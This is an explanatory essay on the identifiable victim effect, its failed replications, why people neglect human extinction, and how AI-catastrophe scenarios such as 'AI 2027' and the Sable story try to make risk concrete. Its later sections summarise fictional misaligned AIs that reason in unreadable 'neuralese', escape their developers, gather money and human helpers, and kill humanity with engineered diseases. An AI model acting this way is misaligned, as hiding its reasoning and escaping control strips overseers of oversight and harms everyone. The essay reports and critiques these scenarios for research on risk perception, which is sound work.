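# Why extinction and AI catastrophe lack identifiable victims, and attempts to supply them

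## Identified, statistical and future victims

The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to give more help to a particular person in danger than to people who will be harmed but whom nobody can yet identify. Psychologists and economists have studied it mainly through small gifts to charity. Some writers also use it to explain why people seem so unmoved by existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Their examples include risks from advanced AI, since nobody can yet point to a victim.

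The distinction between identified and statistical victims goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. He thought strangers would swamp the post office with coins for her. Then he imagined a report that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and cause a "barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths". He expected few people to grieve or donate in response. Schelling wanted a way to value safety measures, and Banzhaf (2014) recounts in *Retrospectives* that he proposed thinking about risks instead of individual lives, hoping to avoid the moral problems of pricing a life. Banzhaf concludes that this only added to those problems.

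The girl is an identified victim, meaning a particular person known to be harmed or in danger, whether or not there is a name or photograph. The hospital patients are statistical victims, because some members of a large group will die but nobody knows which. People who will die on the roads next year are also statistical victims, and most of them are alive today.

Future people, who will exist only if humanity survives, are a third case. Some of Schelling's patients will die for lack of care, whereas if humanity dies out next year, the people who would have lived in the twenty-third century will never exist. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist, which seems to exclude people who are never born. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present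 decisions, usually count it as a loss.

Scope neglect, which is distinct from the identifiable victim effect, occurs when concern, or willingness to pay, does not grow in proportion to the number harmed. In the standard example, from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. People would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000. None of the birds was individually identified, so scope neglect can occur without an identified victim. A stronger claim, "compassion fade", is that concern falls as the number of victims grows. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, supports this claim, as larger groups of victims drew less help.

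### Four possible causes

The girl in Schelling's example differs from the patients in several ways, any of which might explain why she gets the money. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) listed four of these differences in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*.

Vividness is the obvious reason people respond more strongly to identified victims than to statistical ones. In 1987, eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure spent 58 hours down a well in Texas. Americans watched the rescue and her weeping parents on television, and her family received over $700,000. Certainty is another reason. An identified victim will usually die unless someone acts, while statistical deaths are only probable, and people tend to weigh a sure loss more heavily than an uncertain one of the same average size.

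The share of the endangered group that can be saved may matter too. If 120 people are likely to die in plane crashes this year, they are 120 of the millions who fly, but once a plane carrying all 120 has crashed, they are the whole group. A child in a well is a group of one, so rescuing her saves the whole group. The final factor is timing. People judge an identified victim's case after the event that endangered her, when questions of blame arise, and judge statistical risks beforehand, when weighing costs against benefits feels less heartless.

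To separate these, Jenni and Loewenstein wrote pairs of short scenarios that differed in one factor and gave them to 127 people, mostly students. 86 people rated the importance of each scenario separately, with other questions in between. The other 41 saw each pair side by side and chose the more important case, or "equally important". Jenni and Loewenstein included the side-by-side version to catch reactions that people would not endorse once they noticed them. The table shows how many people favoured the scenario that the theory predicted, then how many favoured the other. Everyone else treated the two as equal.

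| Possible cause | The pair of scenarios | Separate ratings | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | A crash victim with a short life story, or an anonymous one | 8 to 13 | 4 to 1 |
| Certainty | Ten sure deaths from bad yogurt, or ten expected deaths | 26 to 6 | 11 to 8 |
| Share saved | 25 of 25 road deaths at one interchange, or 25 of 50,000 nationwide | 44 to 13 | 21 to 3 |
| Timing | Someone already exposed to a pesticide, or about to be | 12 to 24 | 7 to 9 |

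Only the share made a clear difference in both the ratings and the direct comparison. Certainty mattered in the ratings but less in the direct comparison. On timing, responses leaned towards prevention, the opposite of what was expected. However, Jenni and Loewenstein later noticed a flaw in that scenario, which was that anyone could protect the second person for free by not spraying the field.

A follow-up study of 121 adults at Pittsburgh airport used better scenarios and first checked that the identifiable victim effect would appear. Respondents imagined running a hospital and turning down either an expensive treatment for a child dying of lead poisoning or an expensive screening programme, each with a 0.1% chance of saving a life. They felt more responsible for the death of the child in the ward than for a death that screening might have prevented. Vividness again made no difference.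 Adding a job, a family and a photograph to a news story about a man or woman trapped in a collapsed garage did not increase support for closing a nearby freeway. Certainty and timing made no significant difference either. The effect of the share of deaths prevented just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .06). People gave higher priority to preventing two pedestrian deaths a year when the text presented them as 2 of the 4 deaths at one intersection than as 2 of 1,700 in Pennsylvania.

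Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the identifiable victim effect might be entirely a matter of share, which goes further than their data. None of the share scenarios included an identified victim, so the answers show that people care about proportions, but not that proportions explain why people respond so strongly to a child in a well. As they noted, a programme that ends all the deaths at one interchange may also sound more effective or more believable than one that slightly reduces a national total. And if share fully explained the effect, the effect would be an odd explanation for indifference to extinction, which endangers everybody.

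### Experiments with real money

It is hard to test the effect of identification alone because a name or a face also carries information, and donors may be responding to that. Small and Loewenstein (2003) avoided this problem in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*. They gave 76 students $10 each in tokens, then had half of them lose all of it by drawing a card. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it. Some drew the recipient's number before deciding how much to give, while others knew they would draw it immediately afterwards. Nobody ever learned whose number it was, yet the average gift was $3.42 in the first group and $2.12 in the second.

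A field version followed, with 234 people in Pittsburgh who had just earned $5 for a survey. A letter asked them to help the housing charity Habitat for Humanity build a home for one of four needy families. Some read that the charity had already chosen the family and others that it would choose later, but neither group learned which family. People gave an average of $2.93 when the family had been chosen and $2.33 when it had not. The samples are small, and the field result only just reaches significance. Still, the two studies are the cleanest evidence for the effect, since almost nothing differs between the groups except whether a particular victim has been chosen yet.

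The more widely cited experiment is messier. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) also paid people $5 for a survey, then gave them one of two letters from Save the Children. One letter gave figures on hunger in Africa, including three million children short of food in Malawi and more than 11 million people in need in Ethiopia. The other had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and promised that the money would go to her. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics.

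Half of the 121 participants had first read a short lesson about the identifiable victim effect. The lesson made giving more equal mainly by reducing gifts to Rokia, which fell to $1.36. Gifts to the statistical victims barely changed, at $1.26. "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness," Small and colleagues wrote. In another of their four studies, they put Rokia's story and the statistics in the same letter, and the average gift was $1.43, against $2.38 for Rokia alone. In a different study, people who had just done arithmetic gave Rokia less than people who had just written about their feelings toward words like "baby". Neither exercise increased gifts to the statistical victims.

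Small and colleagues noted that there is no correct amount to give a stranger, so the results show only that donors were inconsistent, not that Rokia got too much or the millions too little. They proposed that a single child stirs sympathy, which deliberate thought then dampens. The evidence for this is mixed. Feelings and gifts were more closely correlated among people who read about Rokia without the lesson. But Rokia's readers did not score significantly higher than the rest when rating how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt. The two letters also differ in many ways. Only Rokia's has a picture, a story, a single beneficiary and a problem that $5 might plausibly reduce.

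In *The identified victim effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) varied the number of sick children in an appeal (one or eight) and whether readers learned who the children were. Identifying the children increased what people would contribute when there was only one child, but had essentially no effect for a group of eight.

### Meta-analyses and replications

In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of r = .05 between identifying a victim and helping (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). That corresponds to a quarter of one percent of the variation in people's responses. The largest studies found almost no relation, including one with 12,802 participants, where r = .004. Maier and colleagues later reanalysed the same studies with a method that corrects for publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results but not null ones. They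 estimated r = .002 and judged the data about fifteen times more probable if there is no effect than if there is one.

Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia experiment in 2024. FORRT's atlas entry *Sympathy and callousness* lists the replication as a failure. Identification explained .000 of the variance in gifts (95% confidence interval .000 to .003), where Small and colleagues had reported .06. But there was an important difference in method. Participants in the original held five real dollar bills, while Maier and colleagues asked about hypothetical gifts. Saying you would give $3 costs nothing whoever the victim is, which could shrink a real difference.

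Kogut and Ritov's result also failed to replicate. Their second experiment had used a little over a hundred Israeli students. Another team repeated it with 2,003 Americans recruited online, 1,835 of whom passed the checks for inclusion. Participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names, ages and photographs, and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would donate towards a $500,000 drug. Neither the number of children nor whether they were identified affected donations, distress or sympathy.

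Hypothetical money can't explain the missing effect, because the original experiment used it too. The new team did replace the open question about amounts with a choice of whole dollars from $0 to $5, and many people picked the maximum, which leaves less room for a difference to show. They also blurred the photographs slightly and gave the children American names. One of these changes may have hidden the effect, but an effect that disappears so easily is not much use to a charity, or to a theory of why people ignore large risks.

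Tests outside the survey format point the same way. In *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, Lake (2026) reports on a working paper by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam, who reviewed replications in research on giving. The identifiable victim effect was among the findings that did not replicate, failing in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. "Unit asking", in which the fundraiser has donors consider what they would give to help one person before they decide how many to help, did replicate.

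The experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* fit this pattern closely. Unit asking raised the amount people were willing to donate. Adding a child's picture, with or without a description, raised emotion but not donations. In one experiment, a letter from the parents of a child with cancer moved readers more than an account of the hospital's work did, but led them to offer less.

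*What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* supports the contrary view. It pools 21 systematic reviews covering 1,339 studies, and lists emphasizing individual beneficiaries among the tactics with the most robust support. But reviews share the faults of the studies they pool. Bekkers and colleagues warn that meta-analyses of only published work probably overstate effects, because replications keep finding weaker effects than the originals. The reviewers themselves were not certain that their overall estimate, r = .08 across all fundraising tactics, reflects the true effect size.

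Stories about individuals can increase giving even if they do no better than facts. In the first experiment of *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, people who read the testimony of an identified recipient gave more than a control group. So did people who read a philosophical argument for giving, or the measured results of a cash-transfer programme. Only a comparison between stories and facts tests the identifiable victim effect. Results may also depend on whether a study measures donations or support for policies. Earlier research on policy support has generally found that appeals about a single victim do worse.

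The identifiable victim effect is small at best and depends on conditions. The best evidence for it comes from a few experiments with modest samples that used real money, a single victim and no accompanying statistics. Even in these, it raised donations by only about a dollar out of a possible five or ten. This evidence is too limited to treat the effect as a settled law of human sympathy, or to infer from it how people respond to the end of the world.

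## Whether missing victims explain the neglect of extinction

Human extinction lacks victims in three senses. It has not happened, so it has harmed nobody yet. Many of those who would lose by it are future people, who would never be born. And it would leave no survivors to turn statistical victims into identified ones, as survivors of ordinary disasters do when they name the dead, hold inquiries and put photographs on the news.

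Extinction is a future harm, but that cannot explain much of its neglect by itself, because next year's road deaths are in the future too. A bigger difference is how the deaths are distributed across possible outcomes. Many people will certainly die on the roads next year, although nobody knows who. By contrast, suppose there is a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 80 million, but there is a 99% chance that nobody dies.

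If people respond mainly to deaths that are certain to happen, they should care little about extinction. But if what matters most is the share of the at-risk group that would die, as Jenni and Loewenstein suggested, extinction should worry people more than any smaller disaster.

Surveys partly support this prediction. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, and 63% agreed. The median respondent wanted to spend 11% of global income on it and guessed that the world now spends 2%. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, however, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The low rank of car crashes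 is a problem for the idea that missing victims explain the ranking, since crashes kill people every day, including many whose names and faces appear in the local news.

So people do care about extinction, but we still need to explain why they put other things first. They don't seem to think it very unlikely. The median American estimate was a 5% chance this century, but the median threshold for making extinction the top priority was 30%. In samples from China, the figures were 15% and 40%. Someone who multiplied probabilities by deaths would probably set the threshold much lower, so before giving extinction priority, people may require a substantial chance that somebody will actually die.

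Even so, this threshold does not seem to determine their priorities. In another experiment with 1,000 people, Coleman and colleagues used a version of unit asking, in which half the participants first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This cut their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more priority over other issues than the control group did. A 10–15 minute lesson on expected value did not raise its priority either. None of these studies varied whether the victims were identified, so they are only indirect evidence about missing victims.

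### Yudkowsky's explanation

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky offered several psychological reasons why people fail to act on extinction risks. One is that people cannot multiply their feeling for one victim by the number of victims. He quotes the scientist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man but talked "impersonally" about a hundred million dead. Experiments show a similar effect, called scope neglect. In one study of chlorinated drinking water, a 600-fold increase in the annual death rate only quadrupled what people would pay to avoid the risk. A common explanation is that people picture one typical case, such as a single bird soaked in oil, and respond to that picture, so the number of victims adds only a little to their response.

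Yudkowsky also argued that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Human extinction would include the deaths of your family, your friends and everyone in your city. But people who would be horrified by a plan to kill everyone in Britain can discuss extinction calmly, he wrote, because they associate the words "human extinction" with novels, prophecy and philosophy. He thought catastrophes on this scale trigger a "different mode of thinking", in which someone who would never hurt a child says that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

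He called this "only an anecdotal observation of mine" and asked for experiments on the psychology of existential risk, because none had been done yet. The chapter doesn't name the identifiable victim effect or cite the research on it. Its argument about multiplication applies to any problem that affects huge numbers of people, including poverty and disease, so it cannot explain why people neglect extinction more than those problems. The argument about descriptions is more relevant, because the words "human extinction" bring no particular person to mind.

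Yudkowsky also suggested that people may neglect existential risks because each looks around to see whether anyone else is alarmed. In an experiment from the 1960s, smoke came into a room from under a door. Among participants who were alone, 75% left to report it, compared with 10% of those who were with two actors who ignored the smoke. Missing victims don't explain this difference, because the participants themselves appeared to be in danger.

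### Experiments on extinction and future suffering

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, ran some of the experiments that Yudkowsky had asked for. They adapted a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people, and one that kills everyone. In their version, the middle catastrophe kills 80% of the world's population. Most people rank the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The question is whether the gap between the first and second outcomes is bigger than the gap between the second and third. Measured by deaths, the first gap is bigger, but someone who cares most about humanity's future will choose the second, because humanity can recover from a catastrophe that kills 80%.

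Only 23% of the British participants who gave the expected ranking chose the second gap, meaning they saw extinction as uniquely bad. Other participants read altered versions, and the researchers repeated the study in the United States.

| Version | What changed | Uniquely bad, Britain | Uniquely bad, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
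| Sterilisation | People lose the ability to have children, but nobody is killed | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder | The text asks readers to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | Humanity, if it survives, has a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people feel strongly for those who die in the catastrophe, and that this distracts them from the loss of the future. If they are right, the problem is almost the reverse of missing victims. Extinction seemed only slightly worse to participants than a disaster humanity could survive because they had billions of victims to think about. Giving those victims names and faces might make people more worried about catastrophes in general, but not about extinction in particular.

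The evidence for this interpretation is weaker than the evidence that people overlook the future. Sterilisation is the best test because the story is still about humans, but in the US sample the difference from the standard version just missed statistical significance (p = .059). People may also think about zebras as a species for reasons unrelated to sympathy. The reminder and the utopia had larger effects in both countries, although putting "the long-term consequences" in bold also hints at the answer the researchers have in mind.

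Coleman and DeSteno (2024), in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, tested whether people feel less for someone who will suffer in the future. In their first experiment, 399 people read about Mary, who breaks her ankle while jogging in either 2022 or 2047. Both groups expected her to feel about the same pain, but the 2047 group was less distressed by it. The difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. A second experiment, in which Mary has trouble breathing, gave a similar result.

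In a third experiment, 2,448 people could donate part of $20 to a clean-air charity, and the researchers carried out the decisions of five people drawn at random. Participants chose to donate an average of $10.50 when told that the charity helps people today and $9.89 when told that it helps people 200 years from now.

Mary is one named person in both versions of her story, so a missing identity cannot explain why people felt less for her in 2047. In a fourth experiment, some participants spent 30 seconds imagining her facial expression and the sounds she made. This raised their empathy for a Mary living 200 years from now to the level that others reported for a Mary living today. Coleman said in Nautilus' *Yes, We Can Care About People Who Don't Exist Yet* (2024) that making other people's well-being vivid and concrete is one way to increase concern for future generations.

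However, no group did the exercise for a present-day Mary, so vivid imagining may work for anybody, not just people in the future. The experiment also measured feelings, not donations. It is also unclear how to apply the exercise to extinction. The future Mary is alive and in pain, but if humanity had died out before she was born, there would be no suffering to picture. Imagining her pain is a reason to make future lives better, but not obviously a reason to ensure that there are any. The utopia version in Schubert and colleagues' study comes closer, because it describes good lives that extinction would prevent.

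### Future people as overlooked victims

Longtermists such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill think that future people matter as much as people alive today, and that losing humanity's whole future would be among the worst things that could happen. Future people cannot vote, protest or complain to a newspaper, so they depend on the living to consider their interests. Nautilus retells an example of MacAskill's in which a hiker finds broken glass on a trail. A child might cut herself on it in a week, a decade or a century, and MacAskill says the harm matters equally whenever it happens.

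The example is persuasive about timing, but the child in it exists by the time she steps on the glass. To show that extinction is bad, a longtermist also has to show that it is good for future people to exist at all. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the importance of reducing extinction risk seems to depend largely on whether humanity's continued existence is morally desirable, and how desirable.

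Many philosophers attribute people's weak feelings for future generations to future discounting, the habit of giving less weight to whatever comes later. Andina and Sacco, in *Feeling Emotions for Future People* (2023), put more of the blame on the identified victim effect and our weaker empathy for people unlike ourselves. They point out that we can grieve for ancestors and cry over characters in novels, though neither exist now. Future people lack the detailed stories that ancestors and characters have. In their abstract, Andina and Sacco call these two limits on our emotions "the main reason" we struggle to care about future people, but in the paper itself they call them only one of the reasons.

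This is a philosophical argument without a new experiment. Its evidence for the identified victim effect comes partly from Kogut and Ritov's study of sick children, which later failed to replicate. The comparison with novels does not depend on that study. It shows that people can feel for someone who does not exist, but not that lack of detail matters more than distance in time. In the experiments with Mary, the date alone weakened empathy.

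### Whether the neglect is a bias at all

All these explanations assume that people ought to care more about extinction than they do. Some philosophers would say that at least part of the apparent neglect is reasonable.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that we wrong nobody by failing to create them. She is a contractualist, who judges an act by whether it follows principles that no individual could reasonably reject. A person who is never created bears no burden from a principle that lets us not create them. On her view, existence is not itself an interest, because a person must exist before they can have any interests. If people who are never created did have a complaint, almost everything we do would be wrong, because even everyday choices affect who gets born.

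Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply with an idea from Parfit's last paper. Being alive can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. They argue that if we choose not to create someone who would have a happy life, we reject an outcome that would be good for that person. This denies them a benefit, even though it leaves nobody worse off. Similarly, they add, we already accept that the misery a person would suffer is a reason not to create them. The claims of possible people can also be weaker than those of people who already exist, which makes it less worrying that every choice would be wrong.

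The reply shows that a contractualist could count the unborn, but it leaves open how much they should count. Finneron-Burns agrees that extinction would be wrong if it killed people who are already alive, and the 80 million expected deaths in the worked example are all deaths of living people. So her view could excuse indifference to the lost future, but not to a catastrophe that might kill everyone. Most people do not seem to share her view, either. Participants in Coleman and colleagues' surveys gave the duty to protect future generations as one of the strongest reasons why extinction would be bad.

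Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, raises a different objection, about adding up people's complaints. She cites an estimate by MacAskill and Hilary Greaves that we should expect at least 100 trillion future people. With that many people, even a tiny reduction in risk does an enormous amount of expected good. Curran starts from the common intuition that you should stop a train to save a man on the track, however many passengers will be late as a result. On this view, many small complaints do not add up to outweigh one very large one. Her objection does not depend on whether the future people have been born.

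She then imagines Arthur, a philanthropist who can either treat ten patients who will otherwise die or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country, which saves 50 lives in expectation. But each patient stands to gain a life, while each of the 100 million would have their chance of survival raised by one in two million. If Arthur may not add up these small claims, he has to treat the patients.

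Curran's argument doesn't justify ignoring statistical victims in general. In another of his cases, five doses of medicine can either cure Bernard, who is dying, or vaccinate five healthy people, exactly one of whom will otherwise catch the disease. One can reasonably hold that either use saves a life, and that not knowing whose life the vaccine would save doesn't matter. Likewise, if the 100 million people each ran a separate risk, as drivers do, Arthur could expect the research to save about fifty of them. With the AI catastrophe, either everyone dies or nobody does, so he is almost certain that the research will save no one. He can't tell the ten patients that he is letting them die to save others. If Curran is right, the difference between road deaths and extinction matters morally, and people who treat them differently because of it are not simply making a mistake.

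Longtermists can reply that the stakes are high enough to oblige us to act even on small chances. Curran also accepts that her argument could count against refusing to add up people's claims, since the same reasoning seems to rule out many ordinary precautions against natural disasters, which few people would want to abandon. She suggests that there may be no moral theory that both requires us to save the man on the track and lets us prepare for catastrophes.

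Her conclusion also depends on how small the chances are. To show that tiny risks shouldn't be weighed against near-certain death, she describes a man who must cross a road, at a very small risk to his life, to save a choking child. Most people would say he has to cross, but this is much less clear if he has a 1% chance of being killed. Her argument is therefore stronger against a donation that barely changes the odds than against a government policy that could remove most of a 1% risk to everyone alive.

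## Making AI catastrophe concrete with invented scenarios

If the words "human extinction" bring nobody to mind, a writer can try to make the catastrophe concrete with a scenario, a dated or step-by-step story of how it could happen. The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. About a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that made a video about it. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that Vice President JD Vance had also read it.

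Eli Lifland explained the team's reasons for writing a scenario in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety. Plenty of people said that AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked out what that would look like. A concrete story gives critics something definite to dispute. Lifland also thinks that a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to finish it.

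The story starts in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants and goes through 2027 month by month. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and in February 2027 China steals one of its models. By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. Someone leaks the warning signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

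The story then splits into two endings. If the committee votes to race on, misaligned AIs are running almost everything by 2030, and they kill humanity with biological weapons. If it votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a design whose reasoning people can read, and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small group of officials and executives. The team thought the race ending was more likely. They added the other partly to show what success might involve, and partly because a single ending would have made them look more certain than they were.

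Everyone is a victim in the race ending of *AI 2027*, but the reader doesn't get to know any of them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, quotes the death scene in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the rest, who appear only as types such as "preppers in bunkers" and "sailors on submarines". Earlier in the story, people are identified by their offices. The President worries that the AIs might be flattering him, as people do before they betray him, but we learn little else about him. *AI 2027* gives far more space to the inner workings of Agent-4.

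They are not sure that a misaligned AI would kill all humans. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance below 50%, because keeping humans alive would take so few of the AI's resources.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares include a shorter story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic trains an AI, Sable, which escapes, acquires money and human helpers, and releases a virus that gives people cancer. The survivors rely more and more on AI to treat the sick and replace lost workers, until Sable no longer needs them and everyone dies. Yudkowsky and Soares don't present the details as a forecast, and compare humanity to a chess player who can predict losing to a much stronger program without predicting the moves. This story also follows the AI, and describes the dead as populations rather than individuals.

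Both stories supply dates, machines and a cause of death but no identified victim, so if they persuade people, the identifiable victim effect is not the reason. Readers can work out that they and their families would be among the dead, but neither story dwells on one person's suffering the way Coleman and DeSteno's exercise dwelt on Mary's. That may be a missed opportunity, since in one test an invented victim was the most compelling.

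### Using a story to test a policy

Writing a scenario can also help the writer. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, 2025) argues that many proposals fail once someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. One example is the idea that America should beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. A story has to include what America does after it wins the race, which the proposal leaves open. America might sabotage Chinese laboratories, or simply enjoy a year of fast growth before China catches up.

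Another example is making AI companies legally liable for harm. If OpenBrain suspects that Agent-4 is misaligned while a Chinese rival is two months behind, it is hard to write a next scene in which fear of lawsuits determines what the company does. The team accepts that liability might still help with other problems, such as criminals misusing AI.

Writing out a scenario also helped the AI Futures Project find a mistake of its own. While drafting *AI 2040* (2026), the group had the US and China agree to pause AI development, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet, so it added a crash programme to develop that technology. The finished story is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and in it the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

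In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs think in "neuralese", internal signals that people cannot read, so nobody can check what they are planning. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander hopes that researchers deciding whether to use neuralese will remember it as "the decision that doomed humanity". The story could influence that technical decision without anyone sympathizing with a victim.

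The team admits that scenarios have drawbacks. Sentences like "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" are unpleasant to read, so stories leave the probabilities out, and readers can't tell which parts the writers feel sure about. Writers may also overestimate how likely a future is because they have imagined it in detail.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

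Readers can make the same mistake. In one experiment, 88 undergraduates read about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and ranked several statements about her by probability. Of these students, 89% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging a detailed story more probable than a less detailed claim that the story includes.

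Experts also commit the conjunction fallacy. At a forecasting congress, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a break in relations and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure.

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky applied this to predictions. People tend to overestimate the chance that seven events, each 90% likely, will all happen. If the events are independent, that chance is 0.9⁷, or 48%. People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of seven independent events will happen when each is 10% likely. That chance is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

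A scenario comes true only if every step in it happens, but any one of several disasters would be enough to cause extinction. A single gripping story can make one route seem too likely while the reader underrates all the others put together.

This can distort spending as well as beliefs. In one study, business students about to travel to Bangkok were willing to pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip. Yudkowsky feared that people would likewise pay more for protection against one vivid threat than for a general defence that includes it. Readers of *AI 2027* might worry about Chinese spies and bioweapons, and neglect precautions against failures that nobody has turned into a story.

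One remedy is to write several scenarios. Brookings (2020) warns that planners who use only one are more likely to stick too closely to it. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office (GO-Science), builds five contrasting futures from six major uncertainties. That suits officials who want to test policies, but it gives a general reader less of a plot to follow.

Yudkowsky also objected to fiction in a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", complaining that people cite films such as *The Terminator* in arguments about AI as if they were historical cases. A novelist has to choose one event at each point and chooses it to make a good story, whereas a forecaster can assign probabilities to many possible events. He thought a story could shape people's expectations even if they knew it was invented.

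Eighteen years later, Yudkowsky was telling readers the story of Sable. This doesn't flatly contradict his earlier position, because he and Soares argue for their conclusion separately and use the story as an illustration. Joshua Clymer likewise tells readers of *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* that his story is "not a prediction" but his "worst nightmare". But if Yudkowsky was right in 2007, such disclaimers only partly solve the problem.

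### The arguments over AI 2027

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), calls the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He agrees that people are too passive about AI, and he thinks the writing is very effective. That effectiveness is part of his complaint, because he believes the scenario uses narrative technique in place of evidence. He says the story often cuts to politics when it reaches a difficult technical step. For example, readers hear about Agent-3 from the President's briefing instead of learning how anyone built it.

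Marcus also puts numbers on the conjunction objection. If the story needs eight independent things to happen, and each has a 5% chance, which he considers generous, the chance of all eight is about 4 in 100 billion.

This objection is much less damaging than it looks. The steps aren't independent, because an AI that can outdo the best human researchers makes most of the later steps more likely. The 5% is also arbitrary, and giving each step 80% produces 17%. Even a correct calculation would give only the probability of this particular story, not the chance that AI kills or disempowers people by any route, which is what matters. The authors already agree that their details are unlikely. Lifland guessed that the specific goals they gave their AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

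A better version of the objection is that if one step is late, everything after it is late too. Marcus points to a long history of broken promises in AI, including driverless cars. Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but was writing for himself, made a related point in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025). He liked the scenario and shared its pessimism, but called it "unrealistically smooth" because it was written by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. Building projects planned that way usually finish late. Harms thinks wars, new laws and scandals will interrupt AI's progress, and can slow it down more than lucky breakthroughs can speed it up.

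Lifland largely accepts this. He told AXRP that if some very strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any given month leaves it out. But over 30 months, the chance of at least one such event is about 60%, so a story made entirely of likely months is unlikely. He thinks the team should perhaps have included more strange events, but each one would have been improbable, and critics would have singled it out. No single story can avoid this problem, which is a good reason to treat *AI 2027* as one sample from many possible futures.

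Buterin objects to the ending. He argues that the biological attack succeeds so easily because only one side has powerful AI, and he thinks "bio doom" is far less certain if the defenders have it too.

Marcus's most serious charge is that scenarios like AI 2027 speed up the race they warn about. He says they help AI companies raise money by making AGI seem imminent, and that they encourage hawks in Washington and Beijing. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence that it has happened. He is also wrong that the scenario leaves out cooperation with China. Diplomats discuss an arms control treaty in the August 2027 chapter, and the US and China strike a deal in both endings.

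### How the dates have held up

Critics often say that the team predicted superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo has called this uncharitable. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, he wrote that the team had always given a range of dates, that his own median was 2028 and that Lifland's was later still. But he invited the misunderstanding in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), where he predicted AI "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". Lifland concedes that the scenario's title also led many people to fixate on the year.

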